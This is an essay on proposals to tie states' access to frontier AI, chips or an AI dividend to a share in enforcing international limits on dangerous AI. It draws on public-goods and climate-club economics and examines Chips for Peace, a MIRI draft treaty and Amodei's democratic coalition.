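# Tying access to advanced AI to a share in enforcing AI restraint

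## The proposed exchange: AI access for a share of enforcement

Conditional access to advanced AI is a proposed arrangement between states. Members would receive the use of the most capable AI models, the chips to run them, or an "AI dividend" (a payment from income earned by advanced AI). In return, they would help enforce restraint, meaning an agreed limit on developing or spreading dangerous AI. An enforcement duty is an obligation to help make others respect that limit through money, inspectors, intelligence, export controls, sanctions or other action.

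Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, up to trillions in the largest models. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Under API access, the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet, so the developer can end their access. Training and use both depend on AI chips, specialised processors that frontier developers need by the thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100 chips from the American company Nvidia at about $500,000.

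No treaty of this kind exists. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. That same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the signatories, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the pace at which they make their models more capable.

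### Why each state would rather leave enforcement to others

If a few states discover a dangerous AI project and stop it, every state is safer, including those that did nothing. Each state would therefore prefer that others bear the expense and danger, and if enough states act on that preference, the project goes ahead.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies economists' terms for this problem to AI. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it, and one party's use leaves no less for the rest. A stable climate is an example. Free-riding means enjoying such a good without contributing, as a country does if it spends nothing on eradicating a disease but still benefits when the disease is gone. Many can also share a club good, such as a satellite network, but its owners can keep outsiders out. Excludability is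 the degree to which they can do so. For example, the publisher of an academic journal can shut out non-subscribers, but less completely once subscribers share copies.

Security from dangerous AI is a public good in this sense. API access to a frontier model is close to a club good, although computing capacity is finite and heavy use by one member can slow the service for another. Under the proposed exchange, a state must contribute to security, which others can't withhold from it, in order to get API access, which they can. Making cooperation on one issue a condition for benefits on another is known as issue linkage.

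A public good can be supplied even when some free-ride on it. Blomquist and colleagues point to what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. The United States and China might enforce a limit on AI for their own benefit, even if no one else helped. Much depends on how long that would last. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they expect the next-closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If those guesses are roughly right, the two powers could start enforcing a limit alone but would need others' help to sustain it.

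Free-riding also only partly explains why developers race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three AI companies, each of which counts only its own share of a common danger and competes for the commercial prize of being first. In the model, a common rule lowers the risk far more than one company's restraint. But the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and coordination, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, and for 44 percent under a different assumption about the danger of racing at full speed. These figures are for companies and do not carry over to governments. But I think any such scheme faces the same problem, because even states that shared the burden of enforcement perfectly would still have their own reasons to want the lead.

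Enforcement also has to keep up with the technology. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. It finds that cooperation can hold when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one worked example, the pause holds until month 18.9.

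### What enforcement involves and who bears the cost

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposed international agreements and sorted them by the problem each one addresses. Some measures keep known data centers from breaking the rules, mainly through inspectors, cameras and checks on what the chips are computing. Others track new chips from the factory to a monitored site and block sales elsewhere. The rest, including satellites, power-consumption records, informants and signals intelligence, are for finding undeclared chips. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and only three include export controls on AI chips.

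Scher and colleagues add the most coercive measures to the list. Their draft treaty would ban the largest training runs. Its backers would impose sanctions and visa bans on states that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt a project to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks).

These duties fall on different states, and they cost different things:

| Enforcement duty | Who can carry it out | Main cost |
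|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | States that host chip factories and their suppliers | Compliance work for manufacturers |
| Inspecting data centers | Inspectors, with the host state's cooperation | Salaries and equipment; exposure of the host's secrets |
| Export controls | States whose firms sell chips, chipmaking machines or cloud computing | Lost sales |
| Sharing intelligence | States with satellites, agents or access to communications | Agency budgets; the risk of revealing sources |
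| Sanctions | Every state that trades with the target | Lost trade |
| Disabling a project | A few powerful states | The risk of retaliation or war |

Tracking chips depends on very few countries. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. If the Netherlands or Taiwan refused to take part, payments from other countries could not make up for it.

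Finding hidden chips requires help from many more governments. Satellites reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid clusters of more than sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. For clusters between those sizes, enforcement depends largely on sales records, building permits, whistleblowers and local police, most of which only the host country's government can supply. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect detection to be the first part of the system to fail as dangerous work comes to need fewer chips, and expect costs to rise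 as more actors become able to break the rules.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn that states may fear inspections will expose their secrets to adversaries. They suggest automated monitoring as a partial remedy.

### Three bargains

Proposals in this field often conflate three ways a state might earn benefits: restraining itself, paying into a joint budget, and taking part in enforcement.

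Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Several AI proposals copy this form. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring states that lack a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Ho and colleagues suggest offering safe AI technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. In both proposals, access depends on how a state behaves at home.

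Most governments give up little by promising restraint, because they have no frontier AI industry to restrain. A promise from a state that could not build a frontier model also adds little to anyone's security today. Such promises may become more valuable as training gets less expensive. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which would bring dangerous systems within reach of more countries. For now, a state without that ability could add a good deal more to security by contributing money, sharing customs records or refusing to trade with a violator.

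States could share in enforcement by paying into a joint budget for inspectors, laboratories and monitoring equipment. A state could meet its obligation this way without taking any action against another country. In *Chips for Peace*, a proposal that combines regulation, shared benefits and controls on non-members, O'Keefe (2024) observes that funding has been a persistent problem in multilateral arms control.

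Proposals to trade AI access for enforcement concern both money and participation. A state could fully keep its own promise of restraint and still free-ride on both. Participation means taking actions that money cannot buy, such as denying an export license or freezing a company's assets. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's call in June 2026 for a democratic coalition that shares supply chains and denies adversaries access. His proposal comes close to trading access for enforcement, since members would presumably have to join in the denial.

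### Atoms for Peace and its disappointments

Nuclear technology is the historical model for sharing a dangerous technology on conditions. *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower 1953), the US president's address to the United Nations General Assembly, proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissionable material to an international agency. The agency would allot it to medicine, agriculture and electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower left the "ratios of contributions" to private talks among the powers. The contributions would have supported these civilian uses, not enforcement, and he saw it as an advantage that work could begin before anyone had agreed on worldwide inspection.

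The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and inspection became one of its main tasks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) later tied access to nuclear technology to inspection. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Article IV gives all parties an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to sharing equipment and knowledge, but transfers depend on safeguards against diversion to weapons.

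This exchange did not cover action against violators. The IAEA can inspect and report, but as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, and each member state must then carry them out at home. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran after an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear program in 2002. A state that applied those sanctions diligently gained no better claim to nuclear technology under Article IV than one that applied them badly.

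Many recipients also think the benefits fell short. O'Keefe reports this view from the Global South and concludes that an AI agreement would need more ambitious commitments. According to a United Nations record of a preparatory meeting for the treaty's 2026 review, the non-aligned states, the largest group of parties, again pressed for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The Vienna Group of Ten, a bloc of mostly European states, pointed out that 146 IAEA members, 35 of them least developed countries, had taken part in technical cooperation. The figure does not show how much help each country received.

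The review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. It was the third in a row to end without consensus. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* lists the conflict in the Middle East and Iran's nuclear program among the disputes, so disappointment over benefits was not the only cause.

The conditions held for as long as they did partly because buyers had no other supplier. The Carnegie Endowment paper traces this to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to curb the supply of nuclear material. It expresses much less confidence that the United States and China would agree on terms for AI, and it warns that strict Western conditions could send countries to China instead. Economists would call that leakage, which means that outsiders get the members-only benefit anyway, from the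 club or from another supplier.

### Turning a voluntary act into an obligation

Governments already have three devices for getting contributions out of reluctant partners.

- **Assessed contributions**, which the United Nations uses, fix each member's payment by an agreed scale, so that a state which pays less owes a debt.
- **Common funding**, which NATO uses, commits allies to set shares of a joint budget, so that approval of the budget also settles what each must pay.
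- **Exclusion from a club**, which the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer applied through trade bans, leaves a state free to refuse but makes it give up the benefit if it does.

The first two work most easily with money. Exclusion can also back a duty to inspect, share intelligence or impose sanctions, provided members can tell whether a state has done its part and can withhold what they offer.

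## Why a members-only benefit can pay for a public good

A state that would not contribute to security it gets anyway may still do so if refusing means losing another benefit. Economists developed this idea for labor unions and pollution treaties long before anyone applied it to AI.

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that the members of a large group will not voluntarily act on a shared interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Each contribution is too small for anyone to notice, so each member would rather free-ride. Members contribute when they face a "selective incentive", a reward or punishment that depends on whether the individual has contributed. Olson drew his examples from American pressure groups. Doctors belonged to their medical societies less for the lobbying than for technical journals and help in malpractice suits, which the societies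 could deny to outsiders. He concluded that the lobbying was a by-product of these services.

Olson set two conditions that matter for AI. The private benefit must be worth more than the cost of supplying it plus the member's dues for the common cause. The organization also needs a surplus to fund the benefit, and a seller with no special advantage in a perfectly competitive market has none. A state that wanted to trade AI access for enforcement would therefore need a lead over other suppliers.

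*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) cites a 1965 article by James Buchanan as an early analysis of clubs. Buchanan asked how many people should share something like a swimming pool. Each extra member lowers the others' share of the cost but adds to the crowd, and the best size is where the two effects balance. The theory holds only if the club can easily turn away people who don't pay. Dues in Buchanan's club pay for the pool itself. Under issue linkage, members also contribute to a public good, which benefits nonmembers too. That creates a conflict over size, because a larger club can contribute more to the public good but is more crowded.

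### A model with ten states

Suppose that ten states each decide, once, whether to enforce a limit on dangerous AI. A state that enforces gives up c = 10, and every state, including the enforcer, gains b = 2 in added security (the units are arbitrary). Each enforcer is worth 20 to the group, twice what it gives up. But it receives only 2 of that itself, so it loses 8 overall whatever the others do, and no state enforces.

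If all ten did, each would gain 20 − 10 = 10. Any one of them could then do better by quitting, since it would still get 18 from the other nine for nothing. In *International Environmental Agreements*, a review of the field, Carraro and Siniscalco call an agreement profitable if its members are better off than with no agreement, and stable if none of them gains by leaving. An agreement among all ten would therefore be profitable but not stable.

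Now add a benefit worth v to each state that enforces, measured after the state has paid for it. A share L of that value leaks to outsiders. If k other states enforce, the payoffs are:

- for a state that enforces: 2k + b − c + v
- for a state that stays out: 2k + Lv

The term 2k appears in both and cancels out. A state joins when (1 − L)v is at least c − b, which is 8 here. With v = 12, the decision depends on leakage as follows:

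| Leakage (L) | Value lost by staying out | Net gain from joining | Smallest v that would keep a state in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 9 | 1 | 10.7 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 6 | −2 | 16 |

If more than a third of the benefit leaks to outsiders, all ten states stop participating at once. This happens because the states are identical, whereas real states would drop out one by one. The total value of the benefit matters less than the part outsiders cannot get. If half the benefit leaks, a provider must offer twice as much as it would with no leakage. Leakage is likely to be much worse when a provider shares a model's weights than when it gives API access.

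The starting case may be too pessimistic because it lets states decide only once. Olson would call ten states an intermediate group, small enough for members to notice what the others do, and such a group may cooperate without rewards. States that meet repeatedly can respond to a refusal by withdrawing their own effort. Nordhaus objects that these punishments also hurt the states that impose them. If nine states stopped enforcing because the tenth had refused, each of the nine would lose a net gain of 8.

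### Trade sanctions and shared research

The economist Scott Barrett proposed using trade as the members-only benefit. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe the idea as threatening trade sanctions to deter free-riding on an environmental agreement. In Barrett's 1997 model, governments that trade with one another also decide how much of a global public good to supply. Without sanctions, they supply too little. A credible threat of sanctions can bring about full cooperation, and since every state then takes part, no state has to restrict trade. The result depends on a minimum participation clause, which brings the treaty into force only when enough states have joined.

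A change to the ten-state model shows why such a clause matters. If we ignore leakage and make each member's benefit 1.2 times the number of members, the benefit is 12 when all ten belong but only 2.4 when two do. Joining is then worthwhile only if the club will have at least seven members, because the benefit is 8.4 with seven but 7.2 with six. A state that expects fewer than six others to join stays out, so the club may never start even though all ten would be better off if they all joined. A treaty that binds nobody until seven have signed removes the risk of signing first. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) that linking trade to a public good is, at best, a coordination game of this sort, in which a state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

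This problem affects access to one provider's model less than it affects a benefit that members build together, because the provider's service works as well for the first member as for the tenth. A club that starts small can still succeed. In the computer simulations of *The Club Approach* (2017), a climate club started by a few major actors could eventually reduce global emissions effectively, provided they were the right ones.

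Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, a working paper for a chapter they published in 1997, use shared research instead of trade. In their model, the environmental agreement is profitable but unstable. They stabilize it by tying it to a joint research agreement that is both profitable and stable, so a country that leaves the environmental agreement also loses its place in the research agreement. They assume that outsiders get no benefit from the research, which means L = 0 in the ten-state example.

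In Carraro and Marchiori's model, joint research lowers the members' production costs, which wins them a larger share of the market. This gain in market share shrinks as more countries join and disappears once all of them have, because no outsiders remain to lose sales. A government that wants AI in order to get ahead of its neighbors would likewise value access less as the neighbors joined, but one that wants it for hospitals or schools would not.

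### The climate club

Nordhaus quantified such a bargain with a model of the world economy. He starts from a world without cooperation, in which each country's carbon price reflects only its own share of the damage from emissions. The average of these prices, weighted by output, equals the efficient price multiplied by the sum of the countries' squared shares of world output. For ten equal countries, the sum is 10 × (1/10)², so they price carbon at a tenth of the efficient level. With the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average is about 12 percent of the efficient level.

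Ordinary treaties barely improve on this. Nordhaus finds that ten identical countries would settle into five pairs, with a price one-fifth of the efficient level. In a larger treaty, each member would have to take account of the damage to every other member, so the agreed price would rise further above what a country would choose for itself, until members were better off leaving.

In Nordhaus's proposed club, members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 regions and uses 2011 data on output, emissions and trade. Each region acts to raise its own national income, and a club counts as stable only if no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving. Nordhaus tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, always setting the carbon price equal to the assumed worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

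| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 to $100 | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 |
| $25 | 2% or more | All 15 |
| $50 | 2% | No stable club; about 3 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 of 15 |
| $100 | 9% | No stable club; about 4 on average |
| $100 | 10%, the highest tested | Fewer than 15 |

At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a small tariff is enough to get countries to join. At $100, even the highest tariff is too low, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of facing a given tariff does not. A small club also does less harm to countries that stay out, since fewer countries levy the tariff. In the ten-state model, this means c − b has grown and v has not. The same would hold for AI, where a government that would help pay for inspectors in return for a given level of access may still refuse to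 stop trading with a major partner for it.

Nordhaus works through the American decision at a price of $25, assuming that all the other high-income countries have joined. With no tariff, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. The tariff would cost the United States $15.6 billion in trade if it stayed out and bring in $36.7 billion if it joined, because it could then tax the countries still outside. The reward for joining is therefore more than twice the penalty for staying out, but that reward would shrink as the club grew and left fewer outsiders to tax.

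The penalty for free-riding has to hurt, but it doesn't have to be related to the offense. Many climate proposals would tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus finds that such charges do little to get countries to join a climate club, partly because much of the pollution comes from things that countries barely export, such as electricity. *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (2025), a study of climate clubs that share technology, describes other research that similarly finds that border charges reduce the shift of emissions abroad but give outsiders too little reason to join. By the same logic, denying a free-rider only the AI tools used for inspections would achieve less than denying it AI services that its businesses depend on.

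Nordhaus ran the model on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, starting from its original members with binding targets and no penalties. In every run, effort collapsed to the level countries would have chosen alone. This fits what happened, though the model also assumes that governments weigh only national income and that outsiders do not retaliate against the tariffs. The second assumption is hard to believe of a large economy. Nordhaus calls the results an extended example rather than a specific treaty proposal, and warns that tying climate policy to tariffs could endanger the world trading system.

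### The credibility of exclusion

In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff raises the income of the country that imposes it, so members profit from punishing outsiders. A ban on AI access lacks this advantage, because cutting off a customer earns the provider nothing. It is more like European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which Nordhaus uses as a contrast to tariffs because they are likely to raise Europeans' own energy prices.

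Suppose one of the ten states provides the benefit and also enforces, and one of the other nine refuses to enforce. Excluding the refuser costs the provider 3 in lost sales and does not get that state to enforce. Considering this case alone, the provider is clearly better off letting the refuser keep the benefit.

The provider has reason to exclude because leniency could lead the eight members who are watching to quit. Each enforcer adds 2 to the provider's security, so it would lose 16 if all eight quit. The provider loses 3 by excluding, so exclusion is worthwhile if leniency would drive away at least two of the eight. If the only possibilities are that all eight stay or all eight leave, exclusion is worthwhile once the chance that they leave exceeds 3 in 16, or about 19 percent.

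Whether a member keeps enforcing depends on how likely it thinks exclusion is. Without leakage, a member saves 8 by refusing to enforce and risks losing access worth 12, so it keeps enforcing only if it puts the chance of exclusion at two thirds or more. With leakage of one quarter, it risks losing only 9, and the necessary chance rises to eight ninths. Members may therefore quit even when they think exclusion is likely, and any chance that the provider would fail to notice a refusal weakens the threat further.

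This is why case-by-case decisions are dangerous for the provider. It knows the loss of 3 precisely but has to guess at the loss of 16, which depends on how other governments react. Every refuser can plead special circumstances, and granting any single exception looks harmless. The other members can foresee this and come to expect leniency, so the arrangement can unravel even though the provider would have gained by refusing exceptions.

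Under an automatic rule, a member that fails in its duty loses access, and restoring it takes a deliberate act. To spare one state, the provider would have to publicly waive the rule that keeps the other eight enforcing. A rule the provider could quietly suspend would be hardly stronger than the provider's discretion, so waiving it has to be difficult, for instance by requiring the other members to vote for the waiver. Nordhaus similarly wanted trade law amended in advance to permit the tariff penalty and forbid retaliation. He also kept the penalty all-or-nothing so that countries would focus on two choices, joining or staying out.

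Automatic rules can cut off a member that did its share but could not prove it. They also don't make every threat believable, and the largest buyers are the hardest to discipline. If a customer's business were worth 20 to the provider, the provider would lose more by excluding it than the 16 at stake, and everyone would know it.

Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied the threat of a trade embargo in a model with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer from climate change. Depending on how different the groups are, the embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases a credible threat of embargo would hold a global agreement together, but the members' threat is not credible. Payments among members sometimes make it credible. In the ten-state example, these payments would be small, because the eight remaining enforcers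 could cover the provider's loss of 3 for less than 0.4 each.

Withholding access is still a better threat than withholding security. Olson considered a case in which a large member of a group threatens to contribute less unless a small member contributes more. Carrying out the threat would hurt the large member more than the small one, because the large member has more at stake in the common good. A great power would be in the same position if it threatened to stop policing dangerous AI unless others helped.

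### Where the bargain breaks down

Real states differ from one another far more than the ten in the example do. In Nordhaus's simulations, Canada joined 88 percent of the clubs that had a tariff, while South Africa, whose economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, joined 45 percent. With worldwide damage of $25 a ton, South Africa would have preferred a carbon price of $9, China $14 and the United States $28. A country with its own frontier AI developers would gain little from access to other countries' AI. If access were worth only 4 to it, it would not join however much leakage fell. A small country with no AI industry might join eagerly but have little enforcement to offer.

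Tailoring the terms to each state invites endless bargaining. Nordhaus gives an example in which three regions share a surplus of 300 and any two can settle the division. If each gets 100, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of the pair a better offer, and any other division can be overturned in the same way. An AI dividend is open to the same haggling because members can divide money any way they like. Access on standard terms is less open to it. Payments can still work under agreed rules, and the Montreal Protocol combined them with trade bans.

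The example also assumes that each state's enforcement adds the same amount of security. Nordhaus cautions that damage with a catastrophic threshold raises different problems for treaty design, and dangerous AI may have such a threshold. Suppose a single haven for a secret project could undo everyone else's work, so that ten enforcers give each state 20 and nine give nothing. The last state to join would then gain 20 for a cost of 10 and would need no reward. But one government with unusually high costs, or one that did not believe in the danger, could stay out and leave the other nine with no added security.

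The provider also bears a cost, which includes the income it gives up. With no leakage, a state would pay up to 12 more for access without duties, but only 4 more if it also had to enforce. A provider that can set its own price therefore loses 8 in fees by attaching the duty, in return for enforcement worth 2 to it. If it cared only about its own gain, it would sell access without the duty, and the group would be worse off, since each enforcer produces 20 in security at a cost of 10. So the exchange needs a provider with an unusually large stake in security, or one that other states compensate. Olson expected the first kind. He wrote that small groups tend toward the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that this might explain why large countries carry so much of the burden in the United Nations and NATO.

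Linkage can also destroy an agreement that was working. If half of the benefit leaks to outsiders, an agreement on AI access alone would still attract all ten states, since members get 12 and outsiders get 6. Adding the enforcement duty, which brings each member a net loss of 8, leaves members 2 worse off than outsiders. All ten then refuse to join, so they lose the access agreement and get no enforcement.

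Carraro and Marchiori prove a general version of this for identical countries. A linked agreement never has more members than an agreement on the members-only benefit alone would have. They then let the countries vote on whether to link the two issues. Under unanimity, and in the usual case where outsiders do better than members, the countries choose linkage only if a country that would otherwise have free-ridden gains by joining the larger coalition for the public good, and that gain exceeds what countries lose when the benefit agreement shrinks. These conditions are easier to meet under majority voting, and when outsiders get less of the benefit. In an early draft of their paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2018) similarly read Nordhaus's results as showing that linkage may produce full cooperation on both trade and climate, partial cooperation on both, or no improvement, depending on the tariff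 and the damage from carbon.

Many governments already buy American AI services without any duty to enforce limits on AI. If the United States added that duty, it would be offering them a worse deal than they have now.

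## Proposals that make access conditional on enforcement

Most proposals for conditional access require little enforcement. They make access depend on membership, and membership depend mainly on restraint at home. Those that also require members to act against outsiders seldom specify how much each member must do or what it would lose by doing less, so a member could free-ride on the others' enforcement.

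### Chips for Peace

Under O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, members would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise see few of them, and stopping non-members from undermining either effort. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation and export controls. The export controls would keep countries with looser rules from building the dangerous systems that members have given up. The plan depends on the ability to cut off chips. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

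The enforcement duty is mostly to control exports. Members would keep AI chips from outsiders, and possibly also large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe expects an early version to resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated Cold War controls on exports to communist countries. He thinks that as the controls became more important, members might want formal procedures to stop the most powerful members from acting alone.

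O'Keefe thinks governments guard their authority over their own AI industries too jealously to accept a world regulator, so the scheme would not have one. Members would negotiate safety standards, a central organization would issue them, and each state would write them into its own law. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works in a similar way. The organization's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and powerful states would also use their own intelligence agencies. A state that fell short of the standards would risk expulsion, which would end its access to frontier hardware and software.

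These checks are meant to show whether a state regulates its own developers. O'Keefe doesn't propose a way to measure how much each member should contribute to controlling outsiders. A member with strict domestic laws but careless customs officers might pass every review. Expulsion is also a severe penalty for a state that does most of its share, so the other members would hesitate to use it.

The countries that would enforce restraint also differ from those that would benefit most. O'Keefe wants the benefits to go especially to poorer countries, which could choose among subsidized use of models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training and cash. But countries that sell chips or chipmaking machines, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, lose the most from export controls, and their companies can already buy frontier AI. Park (2026), in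 *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies if it wants the controls to last. Subsidized AI would do little for those allies, but compensation for lost sales or a stronger defense guarantee might do more.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a detailed treaty that would be governed by an Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China. The Council would act only when both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that would track chips and coordinate inspections. Other parties could suggest amendments but not vote on them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a Council of these two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately".

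The main benefit of joining is the right to have AI chips. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Article VI sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders. Even a party would need the Council's unanimous consent to buy chipmaking machines, since it might otherwise join, build a chip industry and quit.

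In exchange, Article I requires that each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by others to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. The words "or does not impede" remove most of the duty, because a state can comply by staying out of the way. Other articles confirm how little the draft asks of a party outside the Council:

| Task | What a party outside the Council owes |
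|---|---|
| Restraining itself | Bans on large training runs and on dangerous research; declared chips; access for inspectors |
| Paying | Nothing toward the regular budget, which Council members fund through assessed contributions |
| Denying supplies to outsiders | No unauthorized sales of advanced chips or the machines that make them |
| Finding projects in non-party states | Nothing; Article X makes help "encouraged, but not obligated" |
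| Stopping those projects | Assistance or non-interference, as it prefers |

Suppose a small country with one data center of 1,000 AI chips joins. It would have 120 days to register the chips and would then update the register at least every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, admit inspectors and set up an agency to police banned research. It would also have to refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, which would not affect it if it has none to sell. It could then keep buying chips without contributing money or intelligence, or imposing sanctions.

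The Council would have no grounds to punish the country in the example, because it has not violated the agreement. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other parties take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. A party loses its chips for doing too little only if it fails to restrain itself. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it leaves.

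There is a reasonable defense of these terms. A small state's dues would add little to a budget that two superpowers can afford, but only that state can consent to its own inspection. If one hidden project anywhere could defeat the whole agreement, bringing in the last few states matters more than charging them. Members without a vote also have a good argument for not paying. But the exemption would cover every party outside the Council, however rich, including Germany and Japan.

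Scher and colleagues left out a duty to gather intelligence partly because they expect the danger to motivate every party to do so anyway. This is plausible for the United States and China, which have capable intelligence agencies and could change the outcome, but much less so for most other countries, which could free-ride on American and Chinese surveillance.

States outside the treaty could also get part of the benefit. A non-party could rent chips in a member's data center over the internet, provided it used them for permitted purposes. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals, and on API access, only as a possible further step. A government that wanted AI for its hospitals and tax offices could therefore get it without joining. The draft withholds ownership of chips from non-parties, which matters most to states that want their own AI industry or fear depending on another country's.

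MIRI's Technical Governance Team later described how the coalition might attract more members. Members could use its computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and wealthier members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. States that stayed out would face bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials for the AI supply chain, with broader sanctions if necessary. The team worries that small countries will hesitate to join because they would have to share the cost of monitoring outsiders, which is large relative to their economies. It therefore expects the founders to do much of the expensive early work.

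Under the draft, a small country could decline to share those costs. If the founders bear the early expense, every other state has a reason to join late, unless the penalties for staying outside begin early enough to outweigh the savings. Deleting "or does not impede" and charging every party according to its income would bring the draft much closer to a trade of access for enforcement, though it would still need a definition of assistance.

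### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's version began as a plan for geopolitical advantage, an "entente" of democracies that he described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the plan's central bargain, in which the democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Such support is hard to measure, because a government could take the benefits and do nothing more than give speeches in favor of the strategy.

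The newest version, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), sets out the duties more clearly. Members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, and cooperate through their police and intelligence agencies against misuse, such as attempts by terrorists to build biological weapons with AI. They would also coordinate their rules for testing dangerous models, help defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit other countries willing to meet its standards.

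Amodei does not say who would judge whether a member had met the conditions, or how a member might lose its place. Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". If one member let chips through to China, the others would have to decide separately whether to stop supplying it. Each would then be tempted to be lenient, like the provider in the ten-state example.

The two sides of this bargain also conflict. To keep its access attractive, the coalition has to stay ahead of China, which may require faster development, while restraint requires slower development. The MIRI draft has less of this problem because its main benefit is lawful possession of chips, which stays valuable even if frontier AI stops advancing. Amodei's coalition could reduce the conflict by denying China chips instead of speeding up its own development, but that would make it depend even more on allies' enforcement.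 Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since his company sells frontier AI.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American national security interests. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a scenario, based partly on Amodei's account, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They rate the risks of war, loss of control over AI and a lasting bad regime as high, and the risk of misuse by others as low. These ratings are their judgments, and Amodei's 2026 coalition is more cooperative than the project they assess. But they identify a danger that any state asked to join might, by enforcing controls on a rival, help one side win the race rather than help stop it.

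### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers have economic weight but little chance of winning a race to superintelligence or of stopping one alone. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that they agree to act together, without waiting for the United States or China, to push other countries into a system of inspections like the one in MIRI's draft. Their agreement would therefore supply much of the enforcement duty that the draft lacks.

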